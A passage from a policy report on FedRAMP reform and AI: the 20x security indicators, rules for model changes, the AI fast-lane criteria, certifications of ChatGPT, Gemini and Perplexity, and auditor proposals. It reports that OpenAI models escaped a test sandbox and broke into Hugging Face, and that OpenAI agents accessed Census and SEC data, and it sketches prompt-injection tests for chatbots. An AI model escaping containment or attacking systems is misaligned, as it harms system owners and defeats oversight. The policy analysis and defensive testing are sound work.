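Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A new body would oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of companies listed in the United States. FedRAMP and A2LA already oversee cloud assessors, and the Kratos episode shows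 that an overseer can discipline a firm without getting the missing evidence.

The proposal would add audit requirements to government purchasing, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defense. Some of its contributors work at organizations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organizations could gain work from such a rule. That is a reason to look carefully at claims about how much auditing the government should require, though it doesn't undermine the contributors' analysis of access.

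### Assessors paid by the government

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) offers a way to stop developers from paying their own assessors. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, starts from Executive Order 14409's classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set its standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

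Under the proposal, the Defense Department would use federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers do research for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Government agencies with the necessary security clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal explicitly models this division between assessor and decision-maker on FedRAMP.

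It does not copy FedRAMP's method of payment. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so the centers don't rely on AI developers for income and have no stake in how the government classifies a model. This would remove the commercial pressure that ProPublica found among cloud assessors. But it would not make the centers independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so centers that depend on the department would be checking the work of one of its agencies. Publishing the assessment criteria would help outsiders judge whether that relationship had affected the results, though much of the cyber testing would have to stay classified.

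The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would take time and money. It considers both manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Using them would save the year or more that a new cloud assessor spends qualifying. But their staff already have other work, and taxpayers would pay for the assessments, whereas FedRAMP makes companies pay. Time could also be tight because the order limits the government's early access to 30 days.

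The extra cost is easiest to justify for a small number of frontier models that pose serious national security risks. A few research centers could not assess every AI product sold to agencies, and most of those products don't need a classified hacking test. One assessment of a model might serve every product that uses it, although each product could add its own tools and safeguards.

Public funding would also not ensure that the program refuses weak products. FedRAMP's reviewers did not depend on Microsoft for their pay, and they reported their doubts about GCC High plainly, but the program approved it largely because agencies were already using it. A federally funded center could report just as plainly on an AI model, and officials could still face the same pressure to approve it if their agencies already relied on it.

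## What did the 20x overhaul change?

20x changed the evidence a provider must produce and let providers apply directly to FedRAMP, without an agency sponsor. Under 20x, a provider measures whether its security works, using software where possible, whereas under Rev5 it describes in writing how it meets each security control. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened 20x to all providers, also changed how a provider may alter a certified service and what happens if it misses a deadline. Both changes matter for AI because companies often replace their models.

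### From written controls to measured outcomes

A Key Security Indicator, or KSI, is a one-sentence statement of a security outcome. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider to log and monitor changes to its service. Nearly every indicator has a list of related controls from NIST's catalog, so 20x keeps much of the substance of Rev5. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification Rules Reference* counts 46 indicators and 158 rules for Class C, compared with 323 controls on the Rev5 list. The indicator on limiting users' access alone covers dozens of controls, so having fewer indicators doesn't reduce the work proportionally.

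The provider chooses how to demonstrate each outcome. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires it to explain what it measures, how often, and how it knows the results are accurate. If it has no evidence for an indicator, it must give the reason and the resulting risk to customers. Class C providers must also supply up to a year of daily figures. A new service without that history can still qualify if it is ready to collect the data.

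Providers file this record in a version for people and in JSON, a text format that software can read. An agency can then load the figures into its own monitoring tools. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), drawn from an interview with the head of the assessor's federal practice, calls the new format the biggest bottleneck for companies moving from Rev5.

Agencies should also be able to see current results at any time in the provider's trust center, a website for sharing security evidence. Under Rev5, they might be reading about a system as it was six months earlier.

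Assessors still check the evidence. According to Schellman, they ask whether the provider does what it says, whether that achieves the purpose of the indicator, and whether the process is as automated as the provider claims. They watch scripts run and inspect settings live instead of collecting documents in advance. During the pilots, FedRAMP reportedly sent back applications that were less than about 70 percent automated. Most providers are only partly automated, so assessors must explain at length where the automation stops.

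Dropping the sponsor requirement helps companies that have no federal customer yet, because no agency has to read the file and approve the service before FedRAMP certifies it. FedRAMP's own review therefore matters more than it did under the sponsored route.

20x mainly suits software that runs on the large commercial clouds, which already produce much of the evidence. Amazon's AWS matches its tools to particular indicators. One of these tools detects when a system drifts from its intended settings. Schellman warns that services with older or unusual architectures don't yet have a clear path. An AI company that runs models on its own specialized hardware might have more trouble than one that rents standard servers.

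### How a provider proves that its login is secure

The indicator on passwordless login shows how the two routes differ. It requires a provider to use secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise to combine strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. This means a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture and reuse. The indicator covers 17 entries in NIST's catalog. The main entry on the Rev5 side is control IA-02, which requires a provider to identify and authenticate each user individually. FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication* adds that multi-factor login must resist phishing.

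| Stage | Rev5 | 20x at Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's evidence | A written account of how login works, control by control | An explanation of the measures chosen, with data showing whether they work |
| Assessor's check | Interviews, tests and document reviews prescribed for each control | A live check that the measure is accurate and covers every way into the system |
| After certification | Another assessment each year | Daily figures, available for up to a year |

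The software vendor Platform28 offers a sample of the machine-readable evidence. The sample records that multi-factor login is mandatory, that users may log in with security keys or similar devices, and that codes sent by text message or email aren't accepted. It also gives the date software last checked the policy.

Suppose the provider then adds an administrator page that accepts an ordinary password. Under Rev5, customers might not find out until the next annual assessment. A 20x provider that counts logins by method at every login page would see the problem the next day, but one that exports only its main login policy would still report no problem.

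### Does a good metric show that a system is safe?

A security setting can be on while the system remains easy to break into. Platform28's list of common mistakes includes leaving out the accounts that programs use to log in and overlooking administrators' consoles. A provider could make either mistake and still produce a file showing that multi-factor login is mandatory. Coalfire reports a similar criticism that, under FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, providers may rush to meet automation and reporting requirements without making their services much safer.

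FedRAMP's reply is in its guidance for providers, also titled *Key Security Indicators*. FedRAMP tells providers to measure real outcomes, involve the engineers who run the systems, and not treat the indicators as a compliance exercise. It says it is "intentionally vague" about methods because cloud services differ so much. It also wants providers to compete on the quality of their metrics, so that agencies choose the providers with the best evidence.

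This reply is partly convincing. Daily data from a well-chosen measure is better evidence than a paragraph in a security plan, which can also be wrong. An assessor who does the job properly should also catch a missing login page. But a provider can choose measures that make it look good. Competition would correct this only if agencies could tell good measures from bad ones, and many have too few staff to look closely. Some indicators also don't measure outcomes. For example, a provider must keep reviewing its protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic, but regular reviews don't prove that the protection works.

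The Consolidated Rules extend this flexibility to Rev5. FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set in the controls and expects providers to choose their own. A model-testing requirement without a stated method or passing score would fit this approach, but its results would be hard to compare across providers.

### From pilots to open applications

GSA announced 20x in March 2025. FedRAMP (2025) named the first four companies to receive Low pilot authorizations that July: Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. FedRAMP's *Timeline* reports 12 authorizations from 26 submissions when that phase ended in September, with some submissions not yet reviewed. A government shutdown delayed the Moderate pilot until November. By March 2026 that pilot had produced 8 authorizations from 14 submissions, with more to follow.

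FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules in June 2026. It scheduled Class A applications to open on August 3 and Class B and C applications to open on August 31, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

The first full Class C certification went to Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, as *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on November 3. The certification supports use of Perplexity's enterprise product by GSA and the Department of Agriculture. At that point, seven products held Class A certifications, and none held a full Class B or Class D certification under 20x. Twelve held Class B pilot certifications, including Google's Gemini for Government, and about 14 held Class C pilot certifications, including ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

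A pilot certification doesn't show that a product meets all the new rules. FedRAMP (2026) dropped the original 12-month limit on these certifications, but holders must show progress toward the full rules at quarterly meetings or lose their certification. Since October, the FedRAMP Marketplace has labeled these certifications as pilots.

Class A is a much lighter check. It relies on an assessment from another program within the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time. The certification rules require these providers to address only seven indicators and make a review by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor optional. Once an agency starts using the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). If a testing condition applied only from Class B upward,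 agencies could use an untested model under Class A for a year or more.

FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and make it a regular option in early 2027. In October it asked for comments on the pilot's requirements. Until Class D opens, a service that needs the highest level of assurance has to use Rev5.

However, FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5. New applications end in June 2027, and existing certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028. On December 1, 2026, FedRAMP (2026) announced plans to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications during the next phase of 20x. A testing condition written only into the Rev5 control list would therefore soon be obsolete.

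### Changing the model after certification

A provider can usually add a new model to a certified AI service without asking permission, but it must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days after finishing the change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) lists this as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided the new model doesn't expose federal customer data to new services.

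The rules apply to Classes B, C and D and sort changes by their effect on security. The table applies these rules to a chatbot. The first row involves some interpretation, because FedRAMP doesn't mention small model updates.

| Change | Likely category | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, minor updates to the current model | Routine recurring | Nothing beyond its normal records |
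| A new model that doesn't expose federal data to new services | Adaptive | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Sending prompts to a new outside company, or training on federal data | Transformative | Give notice at least 30 and again at least 10 business days before starting, then report afterward |
| Moving the service to a different certification class | Class change | Undergo a new assessment |

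FedRAMP's examples include adding a model but not replacing one. Replacement would probably also count as adaptive, because FedRAMP puts the exchange of similar components in that category. For transformative changes, FedRAMP recommends but doesn't require an outside assessor's review where human judgment is necessary. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change first and do the paperwork later.

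These categories depend mainly on what happens to federal data. A new model could be far better at writing malicious software than the old one and still count as adaptive if it ran on the same servers and handled prompts the same way. A provider might choose the stricter category, transformative, if the model could also take actions that changed the service's risk profile, since that is one of FedRAMP's tests for the category. The provider decides which category applies and must keep records of its reasoning, which FedRAMP can ask to see.

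The notice does have room for information about the model, because it must include the provider's analysis of the change's business or security impact. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked the NIST control on impact analysis to the duty to evaluate changes. NIST's draft AI guidance would extend that control to model behavior. FedRAMP could ask for test results in the notice, though agencies would often receive them after employees had started using the model.

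Testing models before their release to agencies would partly reverse FedRAMP's recent policy. Providers previously had to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP (2026) wanted most Rev5 providers to adopt the newer process by the end of 2026, so that the government could use the latest capabilities "without undue delay." FedRAMP can still require advance approval of changes under a corrective action plan or other agreement. It could use this power to hold back a new model, but designed it for particular providers, mainly those that have broken the rules.

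### Deadlines and penalties

FedRAMP now tests whether providers read its messages. In late 2025, it tried to contact them about an emergency directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems kept many messages from getting through. It then introduced quarterly tests in which a provider must complete a task by a deadline. FedRAMP (2026) reported a response rate of 80 percent in results published in April. In the July test, the first after the grace period ended, FedRAMP received answers for 99 percent of services. It also sent several reminders that month, so the threat of losing certification may not explain all of the improvement.

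The penalties increase in steps. A provider that answers late must submit a corrective action plan, and FedRAMP informs all agencies. If the provider doesn't answer at all, FedRAMP names it publicly and moves to revoke its certification, as it did with ten services in July. The Marketplace can show a service as "In Remediation," and its product pages display corrective action plans and certification history, so agencies can see a problem before FedRAMP removes the service.

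The vulnerability rules require more of providers. FedRAMP considers the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers still use insufficient. In June 2026, CISA told agencies to prioritize security fixes based on factors such as whether attackers could reach a flaw from the internet and whether they were already exploiting it. In response, FedRAMP made its own vulnerability rules mandatory from December 7, 2026, almost six months earlier than planned. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until March 7, 2027 under a corrective action plan. FedRAMP says it will then revoke the certification of any service that doesn't follow the rules.

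The time allowed for a fix depends on how much the flaw could harm agencies, whether attackers can reach it from the internet, and how likely they are to exploit it. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) recommends limits of 4 to 192 days. A provider can meet them by reducing the danger before it completes a full repair. FedRAMP has also replaced the plan of action and milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers had mostly used the plans to leave flaws unfixed for long periods.

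SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that FedRAMP expects providers to mitigate serious internet-facing flaws within two to four days. Pete Waterman, the program's director, said companies that can't fix dangerous flaws quickly should stay out of the federal market. His warning came after OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

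These deadlines could apply to some flaws in a model's behavior. If hidden instructions in a claimant's letter made a chatbot reveal other people's files, the developer probably couldn't retrain the model in four days, but could cut off the chatbot's access to those files on the first day to reduce the danger while working on a better fix.

If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions but affected no federal data, its provider would probably not have to report it under FedRAMP's incident rules. Providers must report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the first report may be due within 15 minutes for a severe incident at Class D.

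Many of the new penalties have not yet taken effect. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026), the last grace periods under the Consolidated Rules end on February 1, 2028, after which noncompliant services will lose their certification. By then FedRAMP may have to decide whether to revoke the certification of a service that many agencies use.

### Could a model evaluation be an indicator?

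A provider could already use some model evaluations as evidence under 20x. One existing indicator requires automated testing of changes throughout deployment, and FedRAMP leaves the choice of tests to the provider. For example, the provider of a benefits chatbot could write 500 fake letters containing hidden instructions and run them through the chatbot every night, using invented claimant records. Software could record how many letters made the chatbot reveal someone else's details. If that number jumped the day after the provider installed a new model, agencies could see the change in the daily data, perhaps before they received formal notice of the new model.

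FedRAMP could also write a new indicator that requires such tests. An existing indicator requires providers to keep testing whether they can recover from incidents, and an indicator on prompt injection could use similar wording.

The provider might adjust the model to resist the attacks in the nightly test's 500 letters but leave it open to slightly different ones. Assessors would need to vary the letters and judge whether they resembled real attacks. FedRAMP would also have to decide whether to set a maximum failure rate, which it avoids doing for most indicators.

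Tests of weapons knowledge would be a poor fit. They can require outside specialists and classified facilities, so a provider couldn't repeat them every night. Unlike a good result on an existing indicator, a high score would show that the model was capable, and possibly dangerous. An indicator might instead track how often the safeguards blocked dangerous requests, but that wouldn't show how much harm the model could do if someone got around them.

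For these tests, a FedRAMP rule would probably work better than an indicator. The pilots included ten indicators for program obligations, such as maintaining a security inbox and reporting significant changes. In the Consolidated Rules, FedRAMP turned them into ordinary rules. A requirement to submit each new model to CAISI and file the result would resemble those obligations. Providers could file the result in the Security Decision Record, where they already explain how they follow each rule and attach any documents the rule requires. FedRAMP could check whether a provider had filed on time without running the test or judging the model itself.

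## What did FedRAMP require of the AI services it moved to the front of the queue?

When FedRAMP began prioritizing AI services in August 2025, it required business features, protection for customers' data, proof of demand, a government sales contract and readiness for a quick review. None of these requirements covered how the models behaved. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity won certifications through this process in early 2026. Before that, the leading AI developers had mostly reached agencies through other companies' clouds.

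### Selling through someone else's cloud

In the spring of 2025, none of the prominent generative AI startups appeared in the FedRAMP Marketplace, according to FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* Yet the National Institutes of Health, the Treasury and NASA were already using ChatGPT. OpenAI's models reached agencies through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic's through Amazon Web Services and the data company Palantir. The hosting company's certification covered the servers, logins and storage, and the model ran inside that environment like any other software. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Gov, which an agency could install in its own Azure cloud.

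This arrangement spared AI developers a lot of work. FedScoop reported that finding an interested agency could take months or years, and that certification could cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had discussed sponsoring OpenAI, but the agency effectively closed before it did so. The arrangement also delayed the government's access to new AI services. An Oracle executive said the company usually added them for commercial customers while the government versions waited in FedRAMP's queue.

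Anthropic tells government customers that its Claude models have no FedRAMP certification of their own, because FedRAMP certifies cloud services and AI models are software components. This would complicate making model testing a condition of certification. If the condition applied only to new applications, it would miss models that agencies use through cloud services that FedRAMP certified years ago. Microsoft told FedScoop that agencies could reach more than 1,800 models through its AI Foundry. If the condition applied to every hosted model, Microsoft would have to produce test results for hundreds of models that other companies built.

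### The framework of 2024

FedRAMP's first plan to prioritize AI services came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. FedRAMP's January 2024 draft proposed giving priority to three products for each of three uses of generative AI: chat interfaces, tools for writing and debugging code, and image generators. Later applicants would wait in the ordinary queue. A product that only included some generative AI might not qualify. Priority would shorten the wait before a review began, but the review would take as long as any other.

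The draft required providers to meet a benchmark threshold, which FedRAMP planned to set at the top quarter of public leaderboards. Each provider chose a benchmark and explained why it suited the product. The maker of a chatbot could use MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, and the maker of a coding tool could use HumanEval, a set of programming problems. All the listed benchmarks measured skill or output quality, not whether a model refused dangerous requests. A more capable model would therefore have moved up the queue whether or not it was safe.

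FedRAMP dropped the benchmarks after receiving more than 200 comments. According to Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools*, a program official said people liked the benchmarks but questioned how they related to different agencies' uses.

GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced the final version that June. FedRAMP would look at model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations, instead of benchmark scores. Providers could use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in. FedRAMP also made the cap flexible and expected to prioritize up to twelve services at first.

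A model card helped show that a product was the kind of AI service FedRAMP prioritized, but the provider also had to show demand for it. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) gave a provider one point for each current agency customer, half a point for each certified service that used its product, and a quarter point for each potential customer. A provider needed three points and at least one current customer. If too many qualified, FedRAMP would start with those in most demand.

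The framework did not last long enough to show whether model cards were useful. Applications opened in June 2024, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* reported that the framework ended with the order. AI companies again had to apply like any other cloud provider or work with a host that already had certification.

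### The criteria of August 2025

The second fast lane began on August 12, 2025, when the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together agencies' technology chiefs, wrote to the FedRAMP Board and urgently asked it to prioritize AI services. The Board endorsed the idea in an electronic vote, and the new policy took effect on August 18. GSA presented it as part of the president's AI Action Plan.

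The lane was for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, and a service had to meet them all:

- It had to offer enterprise features, including single sign-on, automatic management of user accounts, permissions based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
- It had to keep customers' data separate and protected. Anything a model learned from a customer's data had to stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise.
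- At least five of the 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had to want it, or the CIO Council had to recommend it specifically.
- Agencies had to be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of government-wide contracts.
- It had to be able to meet the requirements for a 20x certification within two months of acceptance.

The data criterion comes closest to addressing the model itself, because it covers what a model learns in training, but it only governs where that information may go. A chatbot could meet all five criteria and still invent facts about a benefits claimant, follow instructions hidden in a letter or write a working exploit. FedRAMP had asked for benchmark scores in its 2024 draft and for a model card in the final version, but in 2025 it asked for neither.

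The demand criterion may also make later enforcement harder. It favors products that many agencies want, and FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High suggests that such products are the hardest to refuse once agencies rely on them. The prioritization was also expanding beyond AI. Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) reported that the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, was working with agencies' technology chiefs on a list of services for FedRAMP to prioritize.

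In return, providers needed no agency sponsor, because they followed a version of the first 20x pilot, and they could submit their files at any time. FedRAMP staff advised them before submission. After certification, the staff and the Board would help encourage agencies to adopt the product. Prioritized AI services were later also eligible for the Moderate pilot, which FedRAMP (2026) limited to them, companies that had passed the first pilot, and a few services it considered critical, such as trust centers. GSA acknowledged that the focus on speed would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

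### Promised dates and actual dates

FedRAMP's August policy page listed early November 2025 as the target for ChatGPT Enterprise's Low certification. In December, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) reported that the first three prioritized services were on track for January 2026. GSA didn't name them, but they were presumably the three in the table.

| Service | Gained priority | Target for Low | Low certification | Status in November 2026 |
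|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | By September 2025 | Early November 2025, later January 2026 | January 9, 2026 | Class C pilot (Moderate) |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | Apparently after November 19, 2025 | January 2026 | January 21, 2026 | Class B pilot (Low) |
| Perplexity Enterprise (Perplexity) | By November 19, 2025 | January 2026 | February 1, 2026 | Full Class C |

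The certification dates come from FedRAMP's Marketplace entries for OpenAI's service, *Gemini for Government*, and *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. They may differ from the dates when agencies could start using the services. On February 19, Fast Company's *OpenAI, Google, and Perplexity near approval to host AI directly* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said all three were still "on the verge" of approval.

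OpenAI's certification came about two months late even by the Marketplace date. GSA gave no reason, but the government shutdown that autumn, which held up the Moderate pilot, probably explains some of the delay. OpenAI may still have met the two-month criterion, because a company could be ready on time and then have to wait for FedRAMP to finish its review.

The other two services, Perplexity and Google, moved faster. FedScoop's *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (2025) put Perplexity's acceptance in mid-November, so its Low certification took about two and a half months. GSA (2025) confirmed that only two services had priority then. If Google joined afterward, its certification took about two months or less.

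According to Google, a Low certification covers minimally sensitive information that an agency could release to the public, so a benefits officer could not paste a claimant's file into a chatbot certified only at that level. But Google's *FedRAMP overview* says Gemini for Government also has a High certification through the older Rev5 route, as part of Google Cloud. The same product can have both because the levels concern the sensitivity of the data and the strength of its protection, not how dangerous or reliable the model is.

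OpenAI moved up to Moderate in April 2026. Its certification covered ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the models into their own software. OpenAI (2026) said its engineers had worked through the Key Security Indicators, gathered evidence and gone through several review cycles. Agencies could use its most powerful models at the time, including GPT-5.5. In late November, the Marketplace still listed one agency authorization for the service. That figure probably understates its use. In a blog post that Will quoted, FedRAMP said agencies were using pilot products widely but it lacked the data to show this in the Marketplace.

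Anthropic did not yet have a 20x certification in late November, when FedRAMP listed its application in the "Initial Implementation" phase, with no class assigned and no agency authorizations. Agencies can still use Claude with highly sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic says that Claude for Government and the versions of Claude hosted by Amazon and Google for government customers are all FedRAMP High, while its ordinary Claude Enterprise product has no FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes the government desktop product as "delivered through a FedRAMP High authorized environment". That wording would fit the older arrangement, in which the model runs inside a certified host.

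### GPT-5.6 in a certified service

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Luna, built for speed; and Terra, a compromise for everyday work. In August, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported that agencies with ChatGPT Enterprise got access one day after the public release. OpenAI added the models under its existing certification. The Department of Health and Human Services received them in late July, and several became available to all its staff.

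Nextgov/FCW reported that this came weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI models including Sol had carried out without human direction.

FedRAMP's Moderate review examined the security of the service that agencies log in to. It could not have assessed GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received the certification in April, more than two months before it unveiled the models. The review also had no reason to include the test environment from which the models escaped, unless that environment handled federal data or could affect it. An agency could rely on the certification as evidence about how OpenAI protected the agency's prompts, but not about Sol's hacking skill or OpenAI's ability to contain a model during testing.

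OpenAI's description of the certified product, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, shows why no new review was necessary. It lists all the "flagship" GPT models that commercial API customers can use, without tying the certification to particular versions. The restrictions mostly concern features and connections. Government requests must go to a separate address, and web search uses stored pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI can therefore replace a flagship model with a much more capable one while live search remains unavailable. Under FedRAMP's rules for changes, OpenAI would normally only have to give notice of a new model afterward.

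The government had tested GPT-5.6 outside FedRAMP. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes weeks of government testing, during which about 20 partners had access to a preview. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) calls GPT-5.6 the first US frontier model cleared through a government access process. No FedRAMP rule required OpenAI to put the test results in its certification file, so an official deciding whether to allow the new models might not find them there.

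Those results might have warned agencies about Sol's abilities, but they would not necessarily have revealed a weakness in OpenAI's test environment. A condition that tests only the model, and not how the company runs its own systems, could miss the failure that let the attack happen. An auditor who examined OpenAI's internal security, as Brundage and colleagues propose, would have had a better chance of finding it.

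The incident had little visible effect on OpenAI's place in the federal market. Despite Waterman's warning to companies with weak security, OpenAI's service was still certified in late November. GSA also negotiated a 50 percent discount on agencies' use of ChatGPT models, including those in FedRAMP environments. Nextgov/FCW did not report that the attack had exposed federal data in ChatGPT Enterprise, and the program's rules focus on federal data.

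DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported a later case in which OpenAI's agents reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. This weakens the argument that a model's hacking ability is a public safety concern with no bearing on federal information. However, an agent can attack a government website without going through a certified service, so testing the models that agencies buy would address only part of the danger.

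### Entry criteria used for speed

The fast lane shows that FedRAMP can quickly write entry criteria for a particular kind of AI. The policy began six days after the CIO Council's letter. Its criteria also went beyond security, since a service had to show demand and be available under a GSA contract. In 2024, FedRAMP had gone further and asked for documents about the model itself. It could easily have written a sixth criterion requiring a provider to file its CAISI test results.

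But a condition for priority is much weaker than a condition for certification. A company that didn't meet the 2025 criteria lost priority but could still seek ordinary certification. FedRAMP would need a stronger legal basis to refuse certification altogether. Priority has also become less valuable since August 2026, when 20x opened to all providers without a sponsor. A company that can get certified quickly through the ordinary route has less reason to accept a test in exchange for priority.

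So far, FedRAMP has used its AI criteria to speed up adoption. GSA said that getting new services authorized in record time "remains the program's number one priority", and the two-month criterion favored companies that could move fast. The emphasis on speed was a reasonable response to a real problem, because before 2026 public servants often had to wait for secure access to tools that the rest of the economy already used. OpenAI argues that they should not have to wait. Supporters of the narrow review can also point out that agencies remain responsible for judging whether a product works.

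The criteria show only that speed came first, not that FedRAMP considered a behavioral test in 2025 and found it impractical. Speed and testing need not have conflicted for GPT-5.6, because government testers had spent weeks with the models before the public release. Requiring OpenAI to file a summary of the test results would probably have added little to the one day that agencies waited.

It would be harder to do this for a model that no government tester had seen, or when the results were classified. Perplexity, which offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside its own, would also have to get test results from companies that compete with it for the same federal customers, and ask again whenever one of them released a new model.

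## Why did the backlog build up, and how was it cleared?

The backlog built up because FedRAMP received more finished files than its staff could review, and the staff tried to resolve nearly every risk in each one. FedRAMP cleared it in 2025 by moving almost all of them onto reviews and narrowing what they checked. GSA credits the 20x overhaul, but most certifications that year came through the older Rev5 route.

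### The record in numbers

FedRAMP began operating in June 2012 and had certified fewer than 350 services by mid-2024. FedRAMP (2025) put its average for the previous five years at under 50 a year. Files were arriving faster than that by fiscal year 2023, when the program received 67, a record at the time. (A federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2025 ran from October 2024 through September 2025.)

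At the start of fiscal 2025, nearly 90 services were waiting, and the program planned to complete only 50 that year, according to FedRAMP (2025). At that pace, the last service in line would have waited almost two years even if no others had joined.

| Date | Services certified | Waiting for final review | Length of final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Under 350 since 2012 | More than 75 | Over a year on average |
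| October 2024 | Slightly over 350 since 2012 | Nearly 90 | Over a year, sometimes almost two |
| July 2025 | 118 so far in fiscal 2025 | Under 15 | Under five weeks |
| September 2025 | 144 in fiscal 2025 | Backlog cleared | Under 30 days |

Of the 144 certifications, 131 came through Rev5 and 13 through the first 20x pilot. GSA reported 114 for July instead of 118, probably because it listed four pilot certifications separately. Even 114 was more than double the total for all of fiscal 2024.

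Most of the increase came after January 2025. FedRAMP certified more than 100 services from February through July, which leaves fewer than 20 for the first four months of the fiscal year.

### What the official backlog counted

A provider using the sponsored route could wait at three stages: while looking for an agency sponsor, while preparing for and undergoing the assessment, and while FedRAMP did its final review. The official backlog covered only the final review. By then the sponsor had approved the service and could use it under its own ATO. Delays at this stage mainly hurt other agencies, which could not yet rely on the shared file, and the provider that wanted to sell to them.

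The figures reflected almost none of the search for a sponsor. A company that spent a year calling agencies and then gave up would not appear in the backlog. For a company that did find a sponsor, FedRAMP estimated that the whole process took two to three years. Faster final reviews could shorten that time but couldn't help a company without a sponsor.

The Joint Authorization Board had offered such companies another route to authorization, but it stopped taking on work nearly a year before FedRAMP had a replacement. In September 2024, Representative Nancy Mace complained that this had left providers "in limbo" after they had invested time and money in the board's process.

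Preparation and assessment were partly visible, because the FedRAMP Marketplace listed a service as "In Process" once an agency confirmed that it intended to approve the service. GAO counted 92 such services in April 2023, alongside 300 certified ones. An "In Process" listing was supposed to last 12 months, but according to Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Moving Beyond In Process*, many lasted much longer because the finished file was waiting for FedRAMP. The "In Process" count therefore included both providers still working on their files and providers that had finished their work.

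Changes to certified services had a separate queue. In December 2023, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that approval of a significant change often took 4 to 12 months. A few overburdened agency security teams handled many of these requests, so businesses could buy a new feature long before agencies could use it.

FedRAMP started fiscal 2025 with nearly 90 files in its backlog and received 69 more by the end of July. After 114 Rev5 certifications, about 45 should have remained, but FedRAMP reported fewer than 15. It may have returned some files to their providers or stopped counting those that needed more work. If so, some providers were still waiting for certification after their files had left the official backlog.

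### GAO's study of January 2024

GAO studied the program during 2023, while the backlog was growing. It sent questionnaires to six large agencies and 13 providers, including three small businesses, and interviewed officials and company representatives. It chose the agencies by the number and kinds of services they had sponsored. Eight providers came from a random sample of services certified or recertified between 2020 and 2022, and the other five sold the services that agencies used most. Two providers didn't answer the questionnaire.

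GAO warned that the answers might not represent agencies or providers in general. The sample also left out companies that had never found a sponsor, so the study probably understated how hard it was to find one.

The study found that the 24 largest agencies' use of certified services rose from 926 authorizations in July 2019 to 1,478 in April 2023. The total had been 390 in June 2017. These figures count each agency's use separately, so one product used by ten agencies counts ten times. Six agencies had at least 100 authorizations each, while 13 had fewer than 50.

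GAO had much more trouble establishing what certification cost. The table shows agencies' estimates for services they sponsored between 2020 and 2022.

| Agency | Services with a cost estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|
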